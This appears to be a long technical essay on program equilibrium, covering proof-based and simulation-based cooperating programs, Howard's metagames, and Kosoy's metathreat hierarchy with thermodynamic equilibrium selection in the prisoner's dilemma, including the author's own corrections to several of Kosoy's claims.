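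Oesterheld describes a version that doesn't need Löb's theorem, in which a program cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates". Against a copy, both halves of the statement describe the same program, so the proof is trivial. Changing the spacing in one program's source code makes the proof only slightly longer.

FairBot as described could search forever, because there is no limit to the length of a proof. A practical version checks only proofs up to length k. A counterpart of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Duclaux and colleagues have specified an exact proof system for these programs and checked their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

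They also settled an open question about what happens when the length-limited FairBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. The proof system works the same whichever action is called "cooperate", so swapping the two labels throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. If the two programs have the same limit, their proof searches must therefore both succeed or both fail, and either way they take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

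The same symmetry means that proof search doesn't inherently favor good outcomes. When k is large, two copies of the mirror-image program defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate. Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, where the programmer has to choose the right prophecy to look for.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score 5 instead of 3 by defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a second program, PrudentBot, that defects in this case. PrudentBot also checks how its opponent would treat a program that always defects, and it defects if the opponent would cooperate even then. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But to cooperate with FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot won't find a false proof that a defector cooperates. This proof assumes that Peano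 arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove, so PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for this step. The more elaborate a program's conditions are, the harder it is for other programs to prove that it will cooperate.

### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs are not much use if the opponent's program is too complicated to prove anything about, as a large neural network may be. A program may still be able to run its opponent, but if each begins by running the other, neither ever finishes.

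Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, say 1%. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each call has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 99 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it, so both players get 3.

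With the payoffs in the table, a player whose program always defects against this program gets 1 + 4ε, or 1.04. If her program instead cooperates with probability c, this program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, because it usually simulates hers and copies the result. Her expected payoff is highest at c = 1 as long as ε is no more than one third.

Proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The simple proof-based program looks for a proof of "if this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so the statement is true and easy to prove, and both programs therefore cooperate.

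This method works less well with three players. If each program has to simulate both of the others, the calls multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε is 1%. They fix this by giving each program a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, in which it looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the top of the list, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates the other programs, giving them the same list with one or more numbers removed from the top. Each simulation therefore starts closer to the number that ends the process, so they all stop. The calculation works like an imaginary repeated game in which each program can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds.

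Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where these programs all receive the same list. Any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than her minimax value are then possible in equilibrium, including payoffs that need correlated actions. The theorem fails if each program has its own private list.

In their counterexample, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead defect and take 14. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do, the lawyer enforces a split that gives everyone 9, but one pirate hiring a lawyer alone can't stop a defector. The other two pirates therefore have to hire a lawyer at the same time to deter Pirate 1.

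Suppose Pirate 1's program defects with probability ¾. The other two simulate her using random numbers independent of hers and each other's, so each sees her defect ¾ of the time, regardless of what she really does. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, so she expects 10.75 pieces instead of 10. If they punish her by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, she still expects about 10.66, because she is first in line. Running more rounds of the simulation doesn't help them, because she can base her decision on a random number that stays the same throughout each chain of simulations. They then see her defect in every round or cooperate in every round.

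Cooper and colleagues show that no program that learns about its opponents only by simulating them can secure full cooperation here without shared randomness. This rules out a general folk theorem for such programs, but Cooper and colleagues prove one for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action, such as the game between the two charitable funds. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can enforce in other games. Oesterheld expects a full folk theorem to hold for proof-based programs with shared randomness, but nobody has published a proof.

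### Programs that cooperate half the time

Proof and simulation make cooperation less fragile, but they don't determine which equilibrium the players should choose. Kosoy's example is a slightly modified copy-matching program that cooperates with a copy of itself only with probability p and still defects against everything else.

If both players submit this program, each gets 1 + 3p − p², which is 3 at p = 1, 2.25 at p = 0.5 and 1.29 at p = 0.1. Yet the pair is an equilibrium for every p from 0 to 1, because a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. If only Row switches to the program that always cooperates with its copies, Column's program defects because the two programs differ. Players at p = 0.5 would therefore have to switch at the same time to get more than 2.25.

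Making the programs recognise each other more flexibly doesn't remove this equilibrium. A program could cooperate with probability one half if it can prove that its opponent does the same, and otherwise defect. The argument from Löb's theorem applies to this program as it does to FairBot, so two of them prove that they will each cooperate half the time, and each player gets 2.25. Simulation doesn't remove the equilibrium either, because the folk theorem of Cooper and colleagues covers every feasible payoff above the minimax value of 1, including 2.25.

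Kosoy's stability test rejects the equilibrium in which both programs always defect, but equilibria with p above 0 pass it, so they cannot be dismissed as unstable either. She considers this a defect of the self-modification game.

Her explanation is that the program contains an infinite tower of threats. At the first level, it threatens to defect against anyone who does not cooperate with probability p. At the second level, it threatens to defect against anyone who does not make the first-level threat. At the third, it threatens anyone who does not make the second-level threat, and so on. The programmer doesn't have to write these threats individually, because a program that requires an exact copy of itself also requires the copy to have the same requirement.

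With p = 0.5, Column would like to cooperate all the time if Row did too, but he doesn't because Row's program would punish him for it. Row would be happy to drop that punishment, but Column's program would punish her for dropping it. Column would be happy to drop this second punishment too, but Row's program would punish him for that. The series continues without end, with each threat kept in place by the next. If it ended, neither player would have a reason to make the final threat, and Kosoy argues that the earlier threats would then collapse one after another.

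## Threats about threats: metagames and the metathreat hierarchy

Kosoy's hierarchy is the endless tower of threats in a copy-matching program, cut off at a chosen level. The game theorist Nigel Howard had already built finite towers of conditional strategies in the 1960s to show how rational players might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Howard's players take turns adding a level, whereas Kosoy's all add one at the same time, and most of her mathematics deals with the consequences of that change.

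### Howard's metagames

Howard set out his theory in two papers in 1966 and in a book, *Paradoxes of Rationality*, in 1971. The basic step is to pick one player and consider the game that would exist if that player chose while knowing the others' strategies. Howard (1974), in *‘General’ Metagames*, calls this game a metagame. In it, the chosen player needs a rule that gives an action for each thing the others might do.

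Suppose Column is the chosen player in the prisoner's dilemma. He has four possible rules, and Row still has two actions:

| | Column always cooperates | Column matches Row | Column does the opposite | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is still mutual defection, in the bottom right corner. If Row cooperates and Column matches her, Column can get 5 instead of 3 by switching to always defecting.

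Now let Row choose while knowing which of the four rules Column has picked. Her strategy has to name an action for each of his rules, so she has 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Bell (1972), in *The Cybernetics of nonzero sum games*, works through the full table and finds three equilibria. (Bell's payoffs are different numbers in the same order, which makes no difference to these equilibria.)

- Row defects whatever Column's rule is, and Column always defects. Each gets 1.
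- Row cooperates only if Column's rule is to match her, and Column matches. Each gets 3.
- Row cooperates if Column's rule is to match her or to always cooperate, and Column matches. Each gets 3.

Suppose Column is a matcher and Row cooperates only with matchers. If Column switches to always defecting, she defects too and he gets 1. If he switches to either of the other two rules, she defects while he cooperates, and he gets 0. Row can't gain by switching either, since defecting against a matcher would give her 1. Her strategy is a best reply to all four of his rules.

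Row's strategy is a metathreat, since she defects unless Column adopts the rule she wants.

According to Bell, Howard proved that further rounds add no new equilibria once each player has had a turn. The order of the turns could still matter, so an outcome counts as metarational only if it is an equilibrium whichever player goes first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet this test, so the theory shows that rational players can cooperate, but not that they will. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, calls a later version of the solution descriptive, not normative.

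Bell sees no clear evidence that it describes anything. The experiments he collects do raise a difficulty. With one much-used set of payoffs, people who played the game up to about forty times cooperated in 20 to 40% of their choices. With some other payoffs in the same order, they cooperated 50 to 60% of the time. Howard's three equilibria depend only on the order of the payoffs, so they can't explain the difference. (Bell had a competing theory to promote, which did use the exact numbers.)

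### Is it still the same game?

The psychologist R. J. Harris objected that the conditional strategies were not in the original game, where the two prisoners sit in separate cells and can only confess or keep quiet. Anatol Rapoport, who had co-written a book on the prisoner's dilemma, replied that a referee always has to work out what the players' strategies imply, so the metagame requires nothing new of the referee. The exchange, which Howard also joined, ran to seven short pieces in *Psychological Reports* in 1969 and 1970.

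Bell sides with Harris. He imagines the district attorney asking the first prisoner whether he confesses. The prisoner says he does, unless the other prisoner answers that he will confess if and only if the first one does. The district attorney then asks the second prisoner, who gives exactly that answer. Bell leaves readers to decide whether a district attorney would accept such replies.

Rapoport is right that a referee could calculate the result, but this doesn't answer Harris's objection. A game's description determines whether players may make their actions depend on each other's rules. The usual story of the prisoners doesn't allow this, but a game between transparent players, who can read each other's decision procedures, does. Harris's objection therefore works against metagames as a solution to the original dilemma, but hardly at all against using them to study transparent players.

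Much the same applies to an objection that Robinson (1975) raised in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*. A player who uses the metagame to convince the other to cooperate can then do better by defecting. Both players can see this, so they face the original dilemma again. The objection assumes that a player can announce one rule and act on another. If Column reads the rule that determines Row's action, Row has no later opportunity to defect.

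Bell also points out that Howard's procedure makes a symmetrical game asymmetrical, and this objection applies to transparent players as well. Row has sixteen strategies and Column has four. Suppose that Row cooperates only with a matcher and Column matches. If Column mistakenly picks "always cooperate" or "do the opposite", he gets 0 and Row gets 5. If Row makes a mistake instead, either nothing changes or both players get 1, so anyone would rather be Row.

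Real negotiators would have to settle who takes which role. Howard applied his theory to the Vietnam War, with each side choosing whether to escalate. One side had to adopt tit-for-tat, and the other had to hold back against tit-for-tat but escalate against certain other policies. Howard left open which side should take which role, and Bell thinks the two sides might regard that as the main issue.

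Despite these objections, the theory had admirers. J. V. Howard (1988), a different Howard, says that Rapoport came to prefer it to his own earlier argument that similar players must choose alike. In his 1980 preface, Schelling concluded that he had been wrong to hope game theorists would turn to practical applications, but named Nigel Howard as one of the exceptions.

### Adding a level for everyone at once

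Kosoy avoids the asymmetry by adding each new level for all players at once. Her construction starts from any game with finitely many actions and a fixed number m of coin flips. Level 0 is the original game, and each later level builds on the one below it.

A strategy at level k+1 is a function π(b, x) that outputs one of the player's own level k strategies. Its inputs are b, the list of all the other players' level k strategies, and x, the result of the player's own m coin flips. So a level 1 strategy responds to the other players' actions, and a level 2 strategy responds to their level 1 strategies.

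Kosoy also requires each π to have some reply a that remains possible whatever the others do. In symbols, there is an a such that for every b, at least one x gives π(b, x) = a. Each sequence of m flips has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the player gives the reply a with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ for every b. The player can choose which reply this is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a level 1 strategy is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating in response to cooperation and q is the probability of cooperating in response to defection. The pair (0, 0) always defects, (1, 1) always cooperates, and (1, 0) is an exact mirror that copies the other player's action. With three coin flips, p and q are multiples of 1/8, which gives 81 pairs. The restriction removes only (1, 0) and its opposite, (0, 1), because they are the only pairs for which no single action is possible against both cooperation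 and defection.

The number of strategies grows very quickly with each level. Kosoy counts two functions as different strategies if they use the coins differently, even if their probabilities are the same. With a single coin flip, each player then has 14 strategies at level 1 and about 1.5 × 10²¹ at level 2, which is too many to find the equilibria of the level 2 game by writing out its payoff table.

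Adding levels for both players at once also creates a circularity that Howard's procedure avoids. In his metagame, Row's strategy takes Column's rule as input and gives her action, and Column's rule then takes that action and gives his, so both actions are determined. But if Row and Column both have level 1 strategies, her action depends on his, which depends on hers, so Kosoy needs a way to determine what they actually do.

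### Breaking the circle

She uses a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is a combination of level k strategies, one for each player. At each step, every player looks at the others' current strategies, flips m coins, and replaces their own strategy with the one π gives.

Suppose m = 3 and both players use (1, 1/8). They always cooperate in response to cooperation, and they cooperate one time in eight in response to defection. The level 0 states are pairs of actions, with Row's action first and C and D for cooperating and defecting. The probabilities of moving from each state to the next are:

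| Current state | Next CC | Next CD | Next DC | Next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 1/8 | 0 | 7/8 | 0 |
| DC | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 1/64 | 7/64 | 7/64 | 49/64 |

Once both players cooperate, they keep cooperating, and from any other state they eventually reach mutual cooperation. The chain therefore has only one stationary distribution (a set of probabilities that stays the same after another step), which assigns probability 1 to mutual cooperation. Kosoy takes this distribution to describe what the players do.

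The steps are only a method of calculation. Each player chooses a strategy once, and the stationary distribution gives the result of those choices. The players don't play the game repeatedly or watch each other change their minds.

Kosoy cites standard results to show that there is only one such distribution. In the two-player case, Row has some reply that she gives with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ whatever Column's current strategy is, and Column has one too. Their coins are independent, so at every step they land on this pair of replies with probability at least 2⁻²ᵐ, whatever their previous strategies were. If we run the chain from two different starting points, we can arrange for both runs to land on this pair together with at least this probability at each step, and to move together from then on. The starting point therefore matters less and less. This rules out two stationary distributions,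 because starting from one rather than the other would make a permanent difference.

With m = 3, the chance is at least 1/64 per step. The restriction therefore guarantees that an answer exists and that anyone can find it by running the chain for long enough. *Confusions re* warns that, for reaction rules in general, a consistent answer may exist without any guarantee that repeated reactions will reach it.

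A player's payoff for a combination of level k+1 strategies is the average of that player's level k payoffs under the stationary distribution. Each level is therefore a finite normal-form game, and we can ask about its equilibria.

### The two-player formula

The stationary distribution for level 1 strategies in the prisoner's dilemma has a short formula. Let Row use (p₁, q₁) and Column use (p₂, q₂), and write d₁ = p₁ − q₁ and d₂ = p₂ − q₂. Each d measures how much that player's behaviour depends on the other's. It is 0 for a player who ignores the other and 1 for a player who mirrors the other exactly.

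Let x be the probability that Row cooperates and y the probability that Column does. Row cooperates with probability p₁ when Column cooperates and q₁ when he defects, so x = p₁y + q₁(1 − y), which is the same as

x = q₁ + d₁y.

In the same way, y = q₂ + d₂x. Substituting this into the equation for x gives

x = (q₁ + q₂d₁) / (1 − d₁d₂),

and swapping the subscripts gives y. The two players act independently under the stationary distribution, because Row's next action depends only on Column's last action and her own coins, and his depends only on her last action and his coins. If their actions were independent before a step, they are still independent after it.

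Here are some results for m = 3, with Row's number first in the last column:

| Row's strategy | Column's strategy | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1/8) | (1, 1/8) | 1 | 1 | 3, 3 |
| (1, 1/8) | (0, 0) | 1/8 | 0 | 0.88, 1.50 |
| (1, 1/8) | (7/8, 0) | 8/15 | 7/15 | 2.08, 2.42 |
| (7/8, 0) | (7/8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |

In the first row, for example, both d's are 7/8. The top of the fraction is 1/8 + 7/64 = 15/64, and the bottom is 1 − 49/64 = 15/64, so x = 1. Against a player who always defects, (1, 1/8) cooperates one time in eight. Row then gets a little less than the 1 she would get by always defecting, and Column gets 1.5. He would still do much better by using (1, 1/8) himself.

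The strategy (7/8, 0) is also close to a mirror, but it errs towards defection instead. It always defects in response to defection, and it defects one time in eight in response to cooperation. Two players who both use it end up defecting all the time. If one player uses it and the other uses (1, 1/8), which errs towards cooperation, each cooperates about half the time.

If both players use the exact mirror, (1, 0), then d₁d₂ = 1 and the formula gives 0/0. If both cooperate, they continue to do so forever, and the same is true if both defect. If one cooperates and the other defects, they swap moves every round. Any mixture of these patterns is stationary, so the strategies don't determine what the players do.

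Limits of near-mirrors give no natural answer for how two exact mirrors would play, because the result depends on which near-mirrors are used. If ε = 2⁻ᵐ, then (1, ε) and (1 − ε, 0) both approach the exact mirror as m grows. Two players using (1, ε) always cooperate, however small ε is, while two players using (1 − ε, 0) never do. If one player uses each, the player with (1, ε) cooperates with probability 1/(2 − ε), which approaches 1/2. The three limits are therefore 1, 0 and 1/2. Kosoy's restriction makes each player lean at least slightly toward cooperation or defection, but she only conjectures which way they would choose to lean in equilibrium.

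The formula also works for players with opposing goals. In Gibbard's jumping game, Amma tries to match Akua's foot and Akua tries to avoid a match. Call the feet C and D. Suppose Amma uses (1, 1/8), which is nearly a mirror, and Akua uses (0, 7/8), which is nearly the opposite. Then Amma lands on foot C with probability 57/113 and Akua with probability 49/113, and they match almost exactly half the time. If Amma were an exact copier and Akua an exact avoider, their repeated reactions would cycle forever.

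### Unwinding

Working out what players with level 2 strategies do in the original game takes two steps. The pair of level 2 strategies gives a stationary distribution over pairs of level 1 strategies. Each of those pairs gives a stationary distribution over actions, and averaging these with weights from the first distribution gives the players' behavior in the original game. Kosoy calls this unwinding. If ν is a probability distribution over combinations π of level k+1 strategies, and μ^π is the stationary distribution for π, then one step of unwinding replaces ν with the sum of ν(π)μ^π over all π. The step is repeated until it reaches level 0.

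Here is an example with m = 3. Call the level 1 strategy (1, 1/8) "nice" and the level 1 strategy (0, 0) "hostile". Suppose Row has the following level 2 strategy:

1. If Column's level 1 strategy is nice, be nice.
2. Otherwise, be hostile with probability 7/8 and nice with probability 1/8.

Row's metathreat is that she will stop responding to Column's actions, and usually defect regardless, unless he adopts the nice way of responding to hers. The restriction holds because being nice always has probability at least 1/8.

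If Column has the same level 2 strategy, the calculation matches the first row of the table, with "nice" replacing cooperating and "hostile" replacing defecting. Both players are nice with probability 1. Two nice players always cooperate, so unwinding ends in mutual cooperation and each gets 3.

Suppose Column is hostile whatever Row does. Then Row is nice one time in eight, and when she is nice she cooperates one time in eight, so she cooperates only one time in 64. Column's payoff is about 1.06. When Row used the nice strategy directly at level 1, Column got 1.5 by always defecting, so the extra level lets Row reduce a defector's payoff.

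The hierarchy has a highest level in both cases. If a player leaves out a level 2 threat in the level 2 game, the other player can respond only to the resulting level 1 strategy and cannot punish the omission itself. A copy-matching program, by contrast, would punish it.

### Where correlation comes from

Unwinding can make the players' actions depend on each other even if they choose their strategies independently. In the game of Chicken, again with three coin flips, suppose Row tosses a coin to choose between two level 1 strategies, always going straight and always swerving. Column's level 1 strategy is to swerve if Row goes straight, and to go straight with probability 7/8 if Row swerves.

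- Half the time, Row has chosen to go straight, so Column swerves.
- Half the time, Row has chosen to swerve. Column goes straight in 7/8 of these cases and swerves in the rest.

The drivers never crash, although Row goes straight half the time and Column 7/16 of the time. Two drivers who chose independently with the same probabilities would crash 7/32 of the time, or about 22%. Row's expected payoff is 3.125 and Column's is 2.875, close to the 3 each could get if both watched the same coin.

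For each pair of level 1 strategies, the two drivers' actions are independent. The correlation appears in the average over pairs, because Column's behaviour is different when Row has chosen a different strategy. (These strategies are not in equilibrium, since Row would rather go straight every time and get 5. They only illustrate how the correlation arises.)

At level 2 this can happen without anyone choosing a strategy at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose Row uses the level 2 metathreat described above. Column's level 2 strategy responds to a nice strategy by being nice with probability 7/8 and hostile otherwise, and responds to anything else by being hostile. By the formula, Row is nice with probability 8/15 and Column with probability 7/15, independently. After the second step of unwinding, each player cooperates about 28% of the time, and both cooperate about 25%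 of the time. If their actions were independent, both would cooperate only about 8% of the time.

*Confusions re* says that the hierarchy basically assumes that the players can observe shared random bits. This fairly describes the two-player result, although the players' strategies are independent at any one level and the shared randomness comes from passing through several levels. Kosoy asks whether giving the players an explicit shared coin would change anything at high levels. She thinks it plausible that adding levels can always replace the coin, but she has no proof.

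### A gap with three players

Kosoy describes the result of a combination of strategies in two ways, which agree for two players but can disagree for three. The check below is my own, including the objection and the examples.

Her definition requires a separate probability distribution for each player, matching how that player responds when the others act independently according to their own distributions. She argues that there is exactly one solution because it is the stationary distribution of the Markov chain. This is correct for two players, since the chain keeps independent actions independent, but with three players, Row and Column can both respond to the third player's last action, which makes their next actions correlated.

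For example, suppose the third player cooperates with probability 1/2 whatever the others do. Row and Column ignore each other, and each cooperates if the third player cooperated and otherwise cooperates with probability 1/8. In the stationary distribution of the chain, Row and Column both cooperate with probability 65/128, or about 51%. Each of them cooperates with probability 9/16, so if their choices were independent, they would both cooperate only about 32% of the time.

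The definition with separate distributions at least has a single solution in that example. It doesn't always. Suppose that all three players use the same rule: cooperate if both of the others cooperate, and otherwise cooperate with probability 1/8. This satisfies Kosoy's restriction for m = 3, because cooperating always has probability at least 1/8. If each player cooperates independently with probability x, then both of the others cooperate with probability x², and the definition requires

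x = x² + (1 − x²)/8.

This simplifies to (7x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, so x = 1 or x = 1/7. The definition therefore allows a case where everyone always cooperates and another where everyone usually defects. The players' payoffs are not well defined until someone specifies which solution to use.

The Markov chain itself, however, has a unique stationary distribution for any number of players, by the same argument as before, with a chance of at least 2⁻ⁿᵐ per step for n players. The simplest repair is to use that joint distribution directly and drop the requirement that the players be independent, which is how *Confusions re* describes the hierarchy. Unwinding still works, because Kosoy already defines it for correlated distributions. In the example, the three players never leave mutual cooperation and eventually leave any other state, so under the repaired definition they all cooperate with probability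 1.

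## Which metathreats survive: equilibrium selection in the prisoner's dilemma

With one level of conditional strategies, players can reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium. If Column uses (0, 0), the level 1 strategy that always defects, Row can do no better than use it as well.

Kosoy regards this equilibrium as unstable. With three coin flips, Row could switch from (0, 0) to (7/8, 0), which usually returns cooperation. She would do just as well against an unconditional defector and better against a player using (1, 1/8). This advantage doesn't affect the Nash equilibrium, which only requires Row's strategy to be a best response to Column's actual strategy.

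### Thermodynamic equilibrium

Kosoy's remedy is to let the players make mistakes, with costly mistakes much rarer than cheap ones. In a thermodynamic equilibrium at temperature T, a player picks each strategy a with probability

μ(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Z,

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a given how the others play, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one strategy pays 1 more than another, the player picks it 2.7 times as often at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at T = 0.1. In the original prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates 23% of the time at T = 1, 10% at T = 1/2 and 1.7% at T = 1/4.

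Equivalently, each player maximises expected payoff plus T times the entropy of their own strategy, −Σ μ(a) ln μ(a). Entropy is largest when the player picks every strategy equally often, so the player trades some payoff for unpredictability, at a rate set by the temperature T. *Trembling hand perfection for mixed quantal/best response equilibria* uses the same kind of reformulation, in which players give best responses to a modified objective.

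A thermodynamic equilibrium exists for any finite game at any positive temperature. The formula continuously maps each set of mixed strategies to a set of mixed strategies, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it maps some set to itself.

Kosoy then defines a zero-temperature equilibrium as any limit of thermodynamic equilibria as the temperature T approaches 0. At least one exists because, by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, every infinite sequence of mixed strategies has a convergent subsequence. The limit is always a Nash equilibrium, because if a strategy falls short of the best one by some fixed amount g, its probability shrinks to zero at least as fast as exp(−g/T).

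Economists already had this idea under the name "logit equilibrium". McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined it, with the same formula, in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and fitted it to experimental data. They also proved that in generic games (those without special coincidences among the payoffs), the logit equilibria select a single Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

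That theorem doesn't make Kosoy's zero-temperature equilibrium unique. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, point out that McKelvey and Palfrey's selection follows one central branch of logit equilibria, while other logit equilibria may have other limits. Kosoy accepts all these limits. Her level 1 games also contain many exact ties, so they are far from generic.

She defines a level k metathreat equilibrium using the level k game with m coin flips. For each m, a zero-temperature equilibrium of this game can be unwound into a probability distribution over plain actions. Any limit of these distributions as m grows is a level k metathreat equilibrium, and every finite game has at least one at every level.

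### The level 1 conjecture

Kosoy conjectures, without proof, that when m is large, the level 1 prisoner's dilemma has only one zero-temperature equilibrium, in which both players use (1, 2⁻ᵐ). This strategy always answers cooperation with cooperation and almost always answers defection with defection. Mutual cooperation would then be the only level 1 metathreat equilibrium.

It is easy to check that (1, 2⁻ᵐ) is a best reply to itself with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that m = 3 and Column uses (1, 1/8). If Row's strategy leads her to cooperate with probability x, Column cooperates with probability y = 1/8 + 7x/8. Row expects

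1 − x + 4y − xy = 1.5 + 2.375x − 0.875x².

This rises steadily from 1.5 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 1, so Row should always cooperate. She can do this by using (1, 1/8) herself. The same argument works for any m ≥ 2. With only one coin flip, Column would forgive half of Row's defections, and Row would do better to cooperate half the time, for a payoff of 3.125.

The argument also depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose defecting against a cooperator pays 9 instead of 5. Against (1, 1/8), Row gets 3 if she always cooperates but 3.56 if she uses (7/8, 0), because the players then spend much of their time in the two outcomes where only one of them defects. Those outcomes pay Row 9 and 0, an average of 4.5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. In general, as m grows, (1, 2⁻ᵐ) stops being a best reply to itself if mutual cooperation pays less than the average of the payoffs for defecting against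 a cooperator and for cooperating against a defector.

Kosoy made this point when Stuart Armstrong asked whether her result would still hold if the payoffs changed but kept their order. It makes her theory quite different from Nigel Howard's metagames, whose equilibria depend only on the order of the payoffs.

### Why ties matter

The calculations in this part are my own. They suggest that the conjecture needs at least two corrections, because many different strategies do equally well in the limit.

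If two strategies tie against everything the other player does at zero temperature, then at a small positive temperature only the other player's mistakes can make their payoffs differ. A mistake that lowers that player's payoff by a fixed amount g has a probability of about exp(−g/T), which shrinks much faster than T. The difference it creates between the tied strategies is therefore tiny even after the formula divides it by T. So if every mistake lowers the payoff by a fixed amount, tied strategies become equally likely.

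Any two players who use strategies of the form (p, 0) with p below 1 always defect, so these strategies all tie, even though they would respond to cooperation differently. Each function in Kosoy's construction specifies an action for every sequence of coin flips. Most of these functions return cooperation about half the time, just as most long series of coin tosses contain about half heads. The typical defector in the limit is therefore close to (1/2, 0), not (0, 0).

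With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row gains by offering such a player a little cooperation. If she cooperates one more time in a hundred, she loses 0.01, because she gets 0 instead of 1. But Column then cooperates one more time in two hundred, which gains Row 0.02. With m = 3, the strategy (1, 1/8) earns an average of 1.25 against the defectors if each is equally likely, compared with 1 for defecting. The defectors are therefore not in equilibrium, which supports Kosoy's conjecture.

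The conjecture does worse with payoffs of 3 for temptation, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Row now loses 0.02 by cooperating one more time in a hundred and gains only 0.01 in return. The strategy (1, 1/8) earns 0.82 against the same mixture, and when m is large, every other offer of cooperation loses too.

In this case, mutual defection survives. Suppose both players put almost all their weight on the strategies (p, 0), in almost equal shares. When T is small enough, the logit formula maps this mixture to another of the same kind. Brouwer's theorem then gives an equilibrium of this kind at each small T, whose limit as T goes to 0 is mutual defection. This happens even though mutual cooperation gives each player 2, twice the average of 3 and −1. Kosoy doesn't specify payoffs for her conjecture, but it can't hold for every prisoner's dilemma that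 meets her condition on that average.

The result depends partly on how one counts strategies. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) cites Gérard Debreu's observation that adding a duplicate of an option can greatly change how often people choose each option, in ways that logit models don't capture. An option that appears twice in the logit formula gets twice the weight. With three coin flips, 70 functions implement (1/2, 0) and only one implements (0, 0), so (1/2, 0) gets 70 times the weight of (0, 0).

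Counting each pair (p, q) only once can change the answer. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and −2 and six coin flips, a small offer of cooperation loses if we count the functions separately, but (1, 1/64) gains slightly if we count each pair once. It seems odd for the outcome to depend on this choice, since functions with the same probabilities lead to the same behaviour.

Ties also cause a problem for the strategy Kosoy expects the players to use, even with the original payoffs. Against (1, 2⁻ᵐ), any allowed strategy of the form (1, q) leads to constant mutual cooperation and earns 3, while every other strategy earns less. So if the players used only (1, 2⁻ᵐ) in the limit, the tied strategies would have to become equally likely, which contradicts the assumption that the players use only one of them.

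Equal shares don't work either. Most of the tied strategies would forgive about half of all defections, and players could exploit this. With m = 3, a player who ignores the other and cooperates half the time would earn 3.13.

Mutual cooperation can probably still survive with a different mixture. Suppose the players use strategies (1, q) with an average q of about one third. Defecting very occasionally then roughly breaks even, so the share of occasional defectors shrinks only about as fast as T. At each temperature, enough of them remain that being too forgiving slightly lowers a player's payoff, which keeps the average q near one third. In the limit the players always cooperate, but they are much more forgiving than Kosoy expects.

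With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, there may be zero-temperature equilibria besides mutual cooperation, in which the players cooperate part of the time. Nobody has published a proof that rules them out.

### Perfect and proper equilibria

Selten's trembling-hand perfection is another way to reject unstable equilibria. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is a limit of situations in which players use every strategy with positive probability, but the probability of mistakes, meaning strategies that aren't best replies, goes to zero. Kosoy considers this too weak, because one can often choose mistakes that protect a bad equilibrium. But she claims that every zero-temperature equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

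This claim is wrong, as the following game shows:

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes up | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row goes down | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going down is weakly dominated for Row because it is never better than going up and sometimes worse. Column always prefers left, so he goes right only by mistake. At T = 1, Row goes up 57% of the time. As T falls, Column's mistakes become rare so quickly that Row has less and less reason to care about them. She goes up 51% of the time at T = 0.2, and in the limit she goes up and down equally often.

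This limit can't be trembling-hand perfect, because going up is strictly better whenever Column has any chance of going right. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) notes that trembling-hand perfection eliminates weakly dominated strategies. Velez and Brown observe that limits of logit equilibria don't always eliminate them. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since people in experiments keep choosing weakly dominated actions.

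Paul Christiano asked Kosoy whether thermodynamic equilibria differ meaningfully from proper equilibria, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978. Proper equilibria restrict players' mistakes more strictly, since a worse strategy must become vanishingly rare compared with a better one, however small the difference in payoff. The game above shows that the two concepts differ at zero temperature, though Kosoy had thought it plausible that they agree there. Going up is better for Row at every positive temperature, so Row would always go up in a proper equilibrium.

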